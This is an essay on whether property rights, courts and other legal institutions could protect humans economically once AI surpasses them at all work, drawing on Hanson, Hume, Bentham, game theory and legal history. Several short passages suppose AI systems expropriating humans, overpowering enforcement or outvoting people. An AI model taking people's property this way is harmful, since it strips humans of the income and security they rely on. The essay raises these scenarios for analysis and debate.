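# Can property rights and other legal institutions protect people in a world of advanced AI?

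## What would it mean for law to protect people from far more capable machines?

If machines outdid people at every kind of work, people would have little to sell and little hope of defending themselves by force. Some economists and writers on AI think people could still live well on income from what they own, as long as property law keeps working. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made an early case for this in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law To Values".

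Hanson argued that once robots become vastly more capable than people, we should mostly care that they are law-abiding enough to respect our property. Most of the experts at a workshop he had just attended thought it very important that future robots have the right values, but he thought they had missed this larger point. He compared the problem to having to leave your country and choose another. You would hardly choose by comparing answers to a survey of moral attitudes. You would want some people you already liked, demand for your skills, cheap goods, and little risk of theft or violence. If you were retiring there, you could worry less about demand for your skills, but the rest would still matter. Hanson thought humans would be in the retiree's position because we would have few skills to offer. He expected the economy to be so rich that our retirement income would buy us a comfortable,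 though not central, place in it.

Hanson attached the condition that robots should keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, because they could drop a separate law for humans without disturbing their own affairs. In a related post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he explained why the income need not be small. Interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings now could keep many descendants alive later if property rights are secure. At 5 per cent compound interest, a sum grows to about 130 times its original size in a century, provided that nobody takes it.

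*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, starts with a doubt about whether far more capable machines would leave people's property alone. A creature able to take a person's property would seem to gain by doing so whenever the property, less the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the person might produce with it. A retiree, for example, produces very little. The reply ends somewhat closer to Hanson's view than it began, but the doubt is a natural one, and any defence of his view has to answer it.

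Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and economists on his podcast, has since argued that once AI systems outcompete people economically, humanity's entire stake in the future depends on whether our present laws, contracts and property rights survive. He has in mind both returns on shares in companies whose value AI has multiplied and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that governments would fund by taxing AI. This broadens Hanson's picture a good deal, because even in a country of honest people, a retiree without savings is in trouble unless the state can raise taxes and pay benefits.

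Patel compares humans in such a world to pensioners in the United States. He estimates that a worker on a six-figure salary pays about a fifth of it to old people, nearly all of them strangers. The worker pays because emigrating or becoming an outlaw would be worse, and affection has little to do with it. Patel thinks AI systems might support humans on similar terms, and he adds that legal institutions have adapted to powerful new entities before.

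### What owning a share consists of

A property right is a claim, enforceable against everyone, to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. A contractual right is enforceable only against the other parties to the contract. If a builder promises to mend your roof, only the builder owes you the work, but everyone has a duty to stay out of your house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, last revised January 2026) divides ordinary title into a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to enter or use it, and a power to transfer the title.

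Philosophers disagree about whether intangible things can be property. Some limit property to land and physical objects, while others include anything that can pass to another person by sale, by will or to creditors in a bankruptcy. British law takes the broader view of company shares, which the Companies Act 2006 classes as personal property and makes transferable under each company's articles.

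Suppose a woman buys a hundred shares in a British company. The Act requires the company to keep a register of its members and record her name and address, the date it registered her, the shares she holds and the amount paid on them. That entry makes her a member. A share certificate alone is not sufficient proof of membership, according to *Register of members*, a note by the law firm Herrington Carmichael that discusses the 2024 Court of Appeal decision *Bland v Keegan*. In a dispute, the register is prima facie evidence, meaning that a judge accepts it unless someone shows it is wrong.

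A shareholder's entry in a company's register is valuable because of what it requires of other people. The company must count her votes and pay her, and no one else, any dividend due on those shares. If it removes her name, she can apply to a court, which can decide who has title to the shares, order the company to correct the register and make it pay her damages. Someone who dishonestly takes her shares may also face a police investigation, because the Theft Act 1968 counts "things in action and other intangible property" as property. A thing in action is a right, such as a share, that its holder can enforce only through legal action.

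She does none of this enforcement herself, and she doesn't pay for most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of a steel factory whose workers occupy it to stop the owner from closing it. She can have the police evict them at public expense. A share depends on enforcement even more than a factory does, because it has no physical form to hold on to. Its owner would have nothing if people, or something else, didn't keep the register, judge disputes and carry out the judgments.

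Lawyers and economists call such arrangements legal institutions, meaning lasting bodies of rules together with the offices that apply them. Her hundred shares depend on four of these institutions: property, contract, the courts and the corporation.

### Why the question has become a practical one

Transformative AI is AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Other definitions use different criteria. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab reports Holden Karnofsky's definition, which requires only a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolutions, in much less time. The second volume of the *Digitalist Papers*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), also requires intelligence beyond that of the most capable humans in multiple fields. The ability to do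 nearly all work matters most for questions about property, because a household that loses its savings today can usually earn some of them back, but under transformative AI it probably couldn't.

Mainstream economists used to doubt forecasts of fast, widespread automation. In a 2026 letter, "We Must Act Now", more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned that AI could outpace the Industrial Revolution in speed and scale and urged governments to act at once, according to Techstrong TV's *Economists Warn AI Could Outpace the Industrial Revolution*. The letter's organiser, Anton Korinek, is a professor at the University of Virginia and a researcher at Anthropic, an AI company. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek grant that predictions about AI are uncertain, but write that leading laboratories and researchers are converging on the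 prediction that it may match or exceed human cognition in virtually all domains within the coming decade.

Much of the recent argument about ownership goes back to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in the last days of 2025. In it, Trammell and Patel (2025) claimed that once AI can substitute for labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, objected in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026). He found it odd to assume that AI this powerful would still be under human control and subject to property laws "as commonly understood in 2025". He expected ideas about property to change considerably.

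Other work from 2026 addresses policy. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a focus on people who enter the transition with little savings and could not support themselves afterward. They set aside how the state would raise the revenue. Patel has discussed how to tax and redistribute AI wealth with Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues in general terms for managing the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions rather than inventing radical new ones. A tax on AI wealth helps only to the extent that the state can collect it, and adapting old institutions makes sense only if they can keep working under the strain. The policy debate therefore depends on an answer to Hanson's question, whether or not its participants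 address it.

### What might last, and for whom

"Property will survive" can mean several things. A hypothetical couple in Leeds own their house outright and draw a pension from a fund that holds company shares. They earn no wages because machines now do the work they once did. Economists would call them rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than from work.

Continuity of the institution means that some system of enforced property continues to exist. It fails for the couple if the courts stop sitting and the police stop answering calls, even if Parliament has repealed nothing and the land register still lists them as owners. They may still live in their house, but only because nobody stronger has tried to take it. They would lose their pension first, since they can lock the house themselves but need the courts to make others pay the pension.

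Continuity of the rules means that the same things can still be owned, by the same kinds of owner, with the same powers. Suppose Parliament lets AI systems make contracts and hold property, as Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose for the sake of human safety, and also lets delivery machines cross private gardens, with full payment to the owners. The rules would have changed substantially, but the courts would still be open and the couple would still have their house and their fund.

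Rules often change in this way, mostly unnoticed. A 2015 Act let British companies keep their members' details on a central register instead of their own, and in 2023 Parliament passed a law to end that option. Neither Act transferred any shares. Some countries recognise a "right to roam", which limits a landowner's right to keep strangers out without changing who owns the land.

Continuity of holdings means that the people who own things now, or their heirs, go on owning them or receive full compensation. Suppose that officials, human or artificial, illegally remove a couple from the land register and their pension fund's books, and judges refuse to hear their complaint. The house's new owner can sue trespassers, sell the house or leave it to his children, as the couple could. The rules haven't changed, and courts still enforce them for everyone else. The institution of property could therefore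 still work well even though the couple had lost their home and pension. Lawyers would call the couple's loss expropriation, which means taking property from its owner without full compensation, whether by force or by changing the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI who answered Trammell and Patel in *Dos Capital* (2026), thinks AI systems might at some point expropriate humans as a group while still respecting one another's property.

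Evidence for one kind of continuity doesn't settle whether the others will hold. A historian who finds some form of enforced ownership in every complex economy has learned something about the institution of property, but not whether a particular couple will keep their house.

Even if the courts, the rules and the couple's own titles all last, the couple may not be safe. Their pension would arrive each month, but firms run by AI may outbid them for electricity or land. Hanson himself allowed in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that other people's richer descendants might outbid yours for homes with a sea view. The couple's share of total wealth may also shrink because other fortunes grow faster, an effect known as dilution, even if nobody takes anything from them. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owners can lose their place in this peaceful way,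 citing the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Even a perfect record of enforcement would therefore not show that lasting rights protect people.

On whether the rights would last in the first place, the disagreement comes down to two arguments.

The contingency argument is that property is a human arrangement sustained by human power and human needs, and that it could change beyond recognition or disappear once those no longer matter. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, compares relying on human legal title in such a world to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

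The stability argument is that any population of separate agents, human or not, needs secure property, because each agent fears being next if a coalition strips one group of what it owns. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), concludes that AI systems that owned property would have reason to leave human owners alone, even after human labour had become worthless.

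## Are property rights human inventions that could have been otherwise?

The contingency argument starts from a claim about the past that is much older than AI: people made property, and they could have made it differently. David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), asked why anyone would leave a stranger's goods alone. He found no natural motive strong enough. People care most about themselves, then family and friends, and least about strangers. Goods also keep their value when they change hands, and there are never enough for everyone. Hume concluded that people restrain themselves through a convention that each follows because he expects the others to.

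Hume's example was two men rowing a boat. Neither has promised the other anything, but each pulls his oar because the other does. Hume thought neighbours leave each other's goods alone for the same reason. The habit spreads slowly, as people learn the trouble that comes from breaking it, and words such as "property" and "right" mean nothing until the habit exists.

Hume also thought the convention would last only while people needed it. Nobody would bother with ownership if everyone cared for strangers as for themselves, as families nearly do for their own members, or if nature supplied everything people wanted, as it nearly does with air and water. *Of Justice* adds the opposite extreme, desperate scarcity. In a shipwreck or a starving city under siege, people seize whatever keeps them alive, and Hume saw no crime in it. AI might instead bring abundance. If machines made food as plentiful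 as air, the couple in Leeds could lose their title to the contents of the fridge and be no worse off, but losing the house would still matter because land in Leeds would still be scarce.

In another passage of *Of Justice*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us suffer for wronging them. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind us, and they could own nothing. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he wrote. He compared their position to that of animals. He also observed that Europeans had imagined themselves just as far above the Indians and had abandoned justice, and even humanity, in dealing with them.

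If people take the place of the weak creatures, Hume's passage reads like an answer to Hanson, who cared more about whether the machines respected the law than about their values. On Hume's account, law stops protecting the weak once the strong have nothing to fear from them, and the weak then depend entirely on the kindness of the strong. But Hume's example leaves out a possibility Hanson relied on, that the machines might use the same courts and property titles as people when dealing with one another.

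### What law adds

Hume thought that property could exist before government. Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, thought that law created all property. By property he meant a person's expectation that he will keep benefiting from a thing. This has little to do with physical possession, since a man may own cloth in the Indies while wearing a coat that belongs to someone else. Without law, a hunter can expect to keep a hidden kill only while he stays awake and stronger than his rivals.

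Bentham was willing to call even the slightest agreement among such hunters law, which brings him closer to Hume than his slogans suggest. But he compared a man's expectation without law to a thread and his expectation with law to a cable, and he wrote that "property and law are born and must die together". The Leeds couple could keep a kettle with only the weak expectation that exists without law, but their pension depends on the stronger one that law provides.

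Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The myth of ownership*, applied a similar idea to tax. They call private property "a legal convention, defined in part by the tax system". *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of their book, explains their reasoning. Pretax income means the income people would have without taxes. But without taxes there would be no government, without government there would be anarchy, and in anarchy nobody would have an income. On this view, workers can be entitled only to what a legitimate system leaves them after tax, so the state isn't taking part of a salary they already own.

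*Property and its Enemies* (2004) traces this argument to a mistake about conventions, because Hume's convention of property is wholly voluntary. That seems right about simple possessions such as kettles, which people can hold without a tax office, but a voluntary convention does little to explain how people own a pension fund. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* defends the argument's conclusion on other grounds. It holds that even if people have a right to the fruits of their labour, nobody could say what those fruits are without laws and norms that settle what counts as fair bargaining and a fair price. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on whether property is natural.

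If Murphy and Nagel are right, the couple could not complain that a new tax took something that was theirs before any law existed. But the universal basic income that Patel has in mind would be as much their own as a dividend. Parliament could cut either by changing a statute. Murphy and Nagel write about what people are entitled to, which is separate from what a future government, or a machine, would let them keep.

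### Ownership in pieces

Lawmakers can also change ownership a little at a time. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers use "property" sometimes for a thing and sometimes for someone's legal interest in it. He argued that the interest consists of "aggregates of abstract legal relations". A landowner and a neighbour with a right of way across the land both hold such an aggregate, and the owner's is simply much larger.

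Hohfeld sorted the relations into pairs, which the couple's house can illustrate. The couple have a right that strangers stay out, so strangers have a duty to stay out. The couple have a privilege of painting the kitchen green, so nobody has a right that they refrain. They have a power to sell the house, which changes what other people owe to whom, and Hohfeld called those people's position a liability. They also have an immunity, because nobody else can sell the house for them, and he called everyone else's lack of that power a disability.

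The couple could lose one of these and keep the rest. If a statute let an official sell their house, they would lose their immunity, but until the official acted they could still turn away trespassers, choose the paint and sell the house themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder case, in which an owner may use a historic building as a shop, a home or a hotel but may not knock it down. If public agencies controlled enough other decisions about the building, its "owner" would become a steward of society's choices.

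Even inheritance can be separated from ownership. John Stuart Mill thought private property included the right to give one's goods to anyone, but he denied that it required children to inherit from a parent who left no instructions. Hanson's savers hope to support descendants a century from now, so besides title in their own names, they need rules that let their property pass to those descendants.

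*Property and Disagreement* (Munzer 2013) recounts that for much of the twentieth century, legal scholars broadly agreed that property was a bundle of relations between people with respect to things. By the mid-1990s, critics were attacking that consensus. Some think ownership is a substantial relation between a person and a thing, much as ordinary speech suggests, and some fear that talk of bundles hides how much property matters to a free society. Scholars who keep the bundle view usually treat the right to exclude others as the most important part of the bundle. Both camps can therefore say that an owner who loses that right has lost nearly everything, but the bundle view makes it easier to see how an owner might lose that much gradually.

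### The natural-rights reply

John Locke would have denied that property rights are human inventions. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018), a course page, compares his view with those of Thomas Hobbes and Hume. Locke held that property rights exist before any state and come from natural law, which no human being made. Hobbes thought there were no property rights outside the state. Hume agreed with Hobbes that people had invented them but thought they could exist without political authority.

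*John Locke on Property* (Mack, 2013) treats Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) as the canonical statement of classical-liberal ideas. Locke argued that a man who gathers acorns or tills a field makes them his own by his labour, provided he leaves "enough and as good" for others. In Locke's view, government then protects what people already own. Robert Nozick revived this view in 1974 and concluded that taxing earnings from labour was on a par with forced labour.

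Some evidence suggests that ownership comes before law. *Property in the Moral Life of Human Beings* (2014) notes that informal holdings in the United States often predated their legal recognition. The essay draws on evolutionary biology and psychology to argue that people's capacity to grasp and use property concepts is too embedded in human nature for property to be only a legal convention. Murphy and Nagel compared property to language, and the essay replies that language has a natural side too. But it grants that modern property involves legal conventions, and it calls the quarrel between conventionalists and natural-rights theorists outmoded.

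Neither version of the reply gives the Leeds couple much security. If Locke is right, a machine that took their house would wrong them, but they would still have lost the house. His argument that ownership comes from labour also fits them poorly, because they live on what machines produce. A follower of Locke who counted those machines as persons rather than tools might conclude that the machines own what they produce. If a sense of ownership is part of human nature, that may explain why people accept property so readily, but it gives no reason to expect the same of machines with a different nature.

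### People who share their food

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some societies lasted for millennia and met all their members' needs without private property, or anything like it, in land and other major resources. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm explained how mobile bands of hunter-gatherers stay roughly equal. Members join forces against anyone who tries to dominate them, starting with ridicule and going as far as expulsion or killing. A hunter who hoarded the meat of a large animal would face the same pressure.

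Foraging bands that share meat still have property. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, an animal traditionally belongs to the owner of the arrow that killed it, and owning it mostly means being responsible for sharing out the meat. Anthropologists disagree about how typical such bands are. Some foraging peoples on the Pacific coast of North America had nobles, slaves and fishing sites that belonged to particular families, and the bands that survived into the twentieth century may not resemble earlier ones. Researchers also disagree about why hunters share. Some see sharing as insurance against a bad week's hunting, while others think a successful hunter gives meat away because refusing would leave him worse off than losing the meat.

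The record is better evidence that property rules can vary than that people can do without them. Any society that wants to avoid conflict needs some property rules, but those rules could open resources to all members or leave their use to collective decisions. Hume thought the basic rule was so simple that every parent must establish it to keep the peace among children. Boehm's account also fits what Hume wrote about weak creatures, since the members of a band can restrain a bully only because together they are stronger than he is.

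### When an owner cannot fight back

The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game called Hawk-Dove to explain why animals settle so many contests without serious injury. The game also fits Hume's rule. Two parties want a prize worth V = 2. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove shares it with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C = 4. The average payoffs are as follows.

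| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 |
| Playing Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

A Hawk does well among Doves, so Hawks spread. When most opponents are Hawks, Doves do better and recover, because a Dove earns 0 against a Hawk while another Hawk would earn −1. If Hawks make up a fraction p of the population, a Hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a Dove earns 1 − p. These payoffs are equal when p is one half, and everyone then earns an average of 0.5 per contest.

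Now suppose that everyone plays Hawk when they already have the prize and Dove otherwise. Each person is the owner in half of the contests and earns 2 in those and nothing in the rest. The average is 1, twice what the mixed population earns, because nobody fights. Breaking the rule lowers a person's average. Someone who always plays Hawk earns 2 as an owner but loses 1 on average as an intruder, and so averages 0.5 overall. Someone who always plays Dove also averages 0.5.

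The players respect ownership without police or judges, much as Hume said people could. They could also have settled on the reverse rule, under which intruders fight and owners give way. Everyone would still earn 1, and no one would gain by breaking the rule. But if the prize were durable, the winner would lose it to the next intruder, so it would be worth less than 2.

All of this assumes that the two sides are equally strong. Suppose one side wins a fight with probability q. Attacking an owner who fights back then earns it 2q − 4(1 − q), or 6q − 4, while walking away earns it nothing. Attacking has a negative expected payoff when q is below two-thirds, so the ownership rule can survive some inequality. Above two-thirds, the stronger side does best to play Hawk in every contest, whoever holds the prize. If it wins nine fights in ten, attacking an owner who resists earns it 1.4 on average,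 while the owner can expect to lose 3.4. The weaker side therefore does best to give way every time, which leaves it with nothing and gives the stronger side the full 2 without a fight. Hume's creatures are in the weaker side's position.

Many people today keep houses they could not defend against a burglar, because someone else would punish the burglar. Suppose an enforcer imposes a penalty of 6 on anyone it catches taking a prize from its owner. If it catches half of the takers, the expected penalty is 3, which is more than the prize is worth, so a weak owner is safe. If it catches only a quarter, the expected penalty falls to 1.5, which is less than the prize is worth, so the owner is no longer safe.

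Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, based his version of the contingency argument on enforcement. In February 2026 he criticized most economic models for assuming that property rights are well defined and enforced. In practice, he wrote, a property right often means that a row exists in a database run by a state or a company. Enforcement depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its ability to monitor what happens and its willingness to act as an independent enforcer. He cited totalitarian, communist and colonial regimes as evidence that private property depends on power even when everyone involved is human. Assuming that property is stable therefore means assuming something about who governs and how.

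Transformative AI could weaken each of these supports. Machines might overpower the police, or do business too quickly for human auditors to follow. Officials who no longer needed people as workers or soldiers might lose interest in their complaints. AI could also make a state much better at catching and stopping thieves, but the couple would then depend even more on the state's willingness to protect them. Other AI systems could also act as enforcers. They might punish an attack on a human owner if existing titles were the focal point of their own dealings, meaning the solution each expects the others to pick.

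Kulveit objects to analyses that leave out the question of whether property will fail, and gives *Capital in the 22nd Century* as one example. He doesn't claim to know that it will. He calculates that if an analysis passes over ten questions that could each reverse its result, and the usual assumption on each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the analysis holds in only 0.6 per cent of cases. This treats the ten questions as independent, which they probably aren't, because a state strong enough to protect property would probably keep some of the other assumptions true as well.

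### What follows from invention

In a comment on Hanson's blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader called property ownership a social and political convention and found it hard to see how it could survive once minds exist in electronic form. The reader imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and asked on what basis 10 billion humans could disagree. But the humans in this example would lose because the machines outnumber and overpower them, and that would be true even if the humans' right to the air came from God rather than convention.

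The philosopher David Lewis explained in 1969 how a rule can be arbitrary and still very hard to change. His account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces it with two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. For Lewis, a pattern of behavior in a recurring situation like this is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers full conformity as long as all but one conform. People must have approximately the same preferences, and there must be an alternative pattern that everyone would have wanted everyone to follow if it had been the practice instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it,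 and so on.

A convention is arbitrary if an alternative was possible, but it stays in place because people expect each other to follow it. A British driver who thinks keeping to the left is arbitrary is correct, but he will still crash if he alone switches to the right. Sweden did change sides in 1967, but its government could tell every driver to switch on the same morning. An arbitrary convention is easy to change only if somebody can move everyone together without too much expense or disruption, or if one party would gain by moving alone.

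Property is more exposed to that kind of defection than traffic rules are. The economist Robert Sugden argued that the owner-keeps rule in Hawk-Dove is not a convention in Lewis's sense. A driver who keeps left wants other drivers to keep left too, but an owner who fights for his own goods would prefer other people to give up theirs without a fight. He doesn't try to take their goods because he fears a costly fight, and he would lose that fear if he were strong enough. A very powerful machine would still gain nothing by driving on the wrong side of a busy road, but it might gain a great deal by ignoring who owns the land.

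Arbitrariness may also be a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman that how arbitrary a convention is depends partly on how likely it is to emerge and then persist. Some rule that lets people keep what they hold seems very likely to do both. A rule that a company must pay dividends to everyone on its share register, even people who have done nothing for it since buying their shares, seems much less likely to.

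The fact that people invented property rights also doesn't mean they should change them. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham told legislators to maintain the existing distribution of property, whether in America, where cultivators owned their land, or even in Russia, where they were slaves. He argued that taking property from one party would attack everyone's security, and that any new distribution would need correcting the next day. He thought subsistence and abundance depended on security because people work willingly when they hope to keep the reward. This argument is somewhat weaker if machines do the work. A legislature could then take the couple's house without discouraging anyone from working, although it might still frighten other owners.

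Showing that property must change also requires showing that whatever now supports it will disappear and that nothing will replace that support. Harold Demsetz's theory that property rights arise when their benefits exceed their costs suggests looking at who would still find them useful. Transformative AI could well take away people's strength and their usefulness as workers, but it would not obviously remove scarcity, and machines that competed for land and electricity might have a use for property rules of their own. Hume's weak creatures have no court to protect them and no place in their masters' dealings with one another. Anyone who thinks people would end up like them has to explain why people would lose both the courts and their place in the machines' dealings.

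## How are legal systems built to resist change?

Over several centuries, lawmakers have added legal protections that make property harder to take and its rules harder to rewrite. People who share Hanson's view that property will last can cite these protections as well as habit, and argue that the protections would still be in place when machines outdo people at every kind of work. How well they would work by then depends on whom each one restrains and who enforces it.

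### Making the state pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", and the Supreme Court later held the states to the same rule. Compensation normally means the market price. A city that takes a $400,000 house to build a road must pay the owner $400,000, so officials have less reason to take it if the road is worth only $100,000 to the public. The owner loses her home but keeps her wealth, which counts as continuity of holdings.

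Governments can still make owners poorer without compensating them, because taxes and limits on how owners use their property usually don't count as takings. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court let the city forbid an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owners, partly because they could still earn a return from the station. New technology can also change what counts as a taking, as it did in *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about aircraft flying low over a farm.

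The European rule is looser. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to the "peaceful enjoyment" of their possessions and lets a state take them only in the public interest and under law. It doesn't mention compensation to citizens, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state must normally pay a sum reasonably related to the property's value, which may be less than the full price. In *James v United Kingdom* (1986), the court rejected a complaint by trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate about an Act that let long leaseholders buy their houses from the estate, sometimes for well under market value.

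Both rules restrain governments, and judges enforce them, but judges have no money or police of their own. If Parliament took the Leeds couple's house without compensation, a British judge could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention but couldn't strike it down. If the couple then won at the European Court of Human Rights, they would still have to wait for the government to pay. The court awarded the former shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company, about €1.87 billion in 2014. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that paying would breach the Russian constitution, and the shareholders are still waiting for the money.

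### Raising the number of votes

Congress can repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority in each house if the president agrees, but it can't repeal the Fifth Amendment that way. Lawyers use the term "entrenchment" for making a rule harder to change than ordinary law.

Amending the US Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and then approval by three-quarters of the states. If every member votes, that means 290 of 435 representatives, 67 of 100 senators and 38 of 50 states. Two-thirds of the states can instead call a convention to propose amendments, though they never have, and 38 states would still have to approve its proposals. Any thirteen states can therefore block an amendment, and the thirteen smallest held only 4.4 per cent of the country's population in the 2020 census. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that comparative studies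 agree the US Constitution is hard to amend, but argues that most of them missed part of the difficulty because they looked only at the written rules.

Entrenchment restrains whoever has an ordinary majority. Judges enforce it by refusing to apply statutes that conflict with the constitution, which works as long as officials obey the judges. Entrenchment doesn't restrain a large enough coalition. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, though enslaved people had been one of the largest kinds of property in the country, and three years later the Fourteenth forbade compensating the former owners. Few people now would wish the threshold had been higher. The Leeds couple have less of this protection than an American household, because a majority of one in Parliament can repeal any British statute.

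### Precedent, registers and a closed list

Judges in England and the United States follow earlier rulings by higher courts on the same point of law. This lets a buyer predict how a dispute over her house would go. Higher courts can reverse lower judges who depart from precedent, but precedent doesn't restrain a legislature. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 1964 that the Crown owed the oil companies compensation. Parliament then cancelled their claims retroactively through the War Damage Act 1965.

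Land registration protects owners against older claims to their property. In England and Wales, a buyer entered in the land register is the legal owner even if an earlier sale of the house was defective. If the registry makes a mistake and the owner loses by it, the registry generally has to compensate them. The registrar and the courts enforce the register against neighbours, forgers and the heirs of former owners, but it gives owners much less protection against the state, which keeps the register.

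Owners also can't invent new kinds of property. According to *Optimal standardization in the law of property* (Merrill and Smith, 2000), courts in all legal systems since feudalism enforce as property only interests built from a list of recognised forms. Lawyers in civil-law countries such as France and Germany call this principle *numerus clausus* ("closed number"). Judges in common-law countries follow it too, but have no name for it.

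Merrill and Smith explained the principle by the burden that unusual rights place on strangers. Suppose a woman could sell the right to wear her watch on Mondays, and that this right bound everyone who later bought the watch. Anyone buying any watch would then have to check whether somebody else had the right to wear it on Mondays. The woman and her customer would ignore this burden because it would fall on other people. A closed list of property rights saves strangers from having to check, but it frustrates a few owners who want something unusual. The woman can still promise by contract to let someone wear her watch on Mondays, but the promise binds only her.

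AI systems that traded with strangers might want a short list of standard forms for the same reason. But if they could check every watch with almost no effort, the list would help them little, and they might prefer forms of ownership that people would struggle to understand.

The closed list of property forms restrains owners and judges, and courts enforce it by declining to recognise any other form. Legislatures can rewrite the list, as Parliament did in 1925 when it cut the legal estates in land in England and Wales to two, freehold and leasehold. Judges sometimes add to it. Chang and Smith (2015), in *The Numerus Clausus Principle, Property Customs*, found that the list is often stricter in the civil codes than in practice, because courts in several jurisdictions have let custom create new forms.

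### Lending to the king

None of this would help owners much if rulers ignored the law whenever they ran short of money. The best-known evidence that law can restrain rulers comes from *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), which studied English government borrowing before and after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

Before 1688, English kings were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He demanded further renewals in later years without paying interest, and the lenders waited until 1628 to be paid. After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges at will.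 Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders normally charge a higher rate when a borrower suddenly wants far more money, so North and Weingast inferred that lenders now trusted the government to keep its word.

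They did not think written rules had done this alone. They argued that a constitution has to be "self-enforcing", meaning that the main parties still want to keep the bargain after they have made it. Kings knew that Parliament had already removed two of their predecessors. William also gained from the arrangement, because Parliament voted him enough tax to fight France. Parliament represented people with wealth, who were unlikely to vote to take their own property. The Bank of England, which a group of lenders founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying interest.

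A ruler's wish to borrow again does not always protect lenders. North and Weingast pointed out that a king fighting for survival cares little about whether he can borrow next year. Some medieval rulers also turned on their lenders once they had found richer ones. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale. A government that could fund itself by taxing machines might likewise come to see human savers as dispensable.

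Economic historians have since disputed most of this account. *Political and Institutional Development in England* (Koyama 2026) reports Gregory Clark's finding that land prices and returns on farmland were unaffected by the Civil War or the Revolution of 1688. If buyers had feared confiscation under the Stuart kings, they would have paid little for land relative to its rent, and more once the danger had passed. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh 2006) found that interest rates on government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved together with Dutch rates. Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Stephan Epstein noted that the Crown was paying 10 per cent on short-term loans in the early 1690s, when France, an absolute monarchy, paid 5.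 He attributed the later fall in England's rates to its belated adoption of ordinary continental methods of finance.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, rescued part of the thesis by narrowing it. He thought the Stuarts had been untrustworthy mainly about Parliament's rights and less so about private property. In his view Parliament's best new weapon was the time limit on taxes. He measured it by the revenue that Parliament could let lapse, discounted for the wait, as a share of the king's whole income:

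T / (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ (P + T)

Here T is the annual revenue that will end in n years unless Parliament renews it, P is the king's permanent annual revenue and r is the discount rate. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, and Cox counted £0.69 million of it as permanent. If the remaining £2.21 million could end in a year and r is 10 per cent, the threat was worth about £2 million, or 69 per cent of their income. For James II the figure was 7 per cent.

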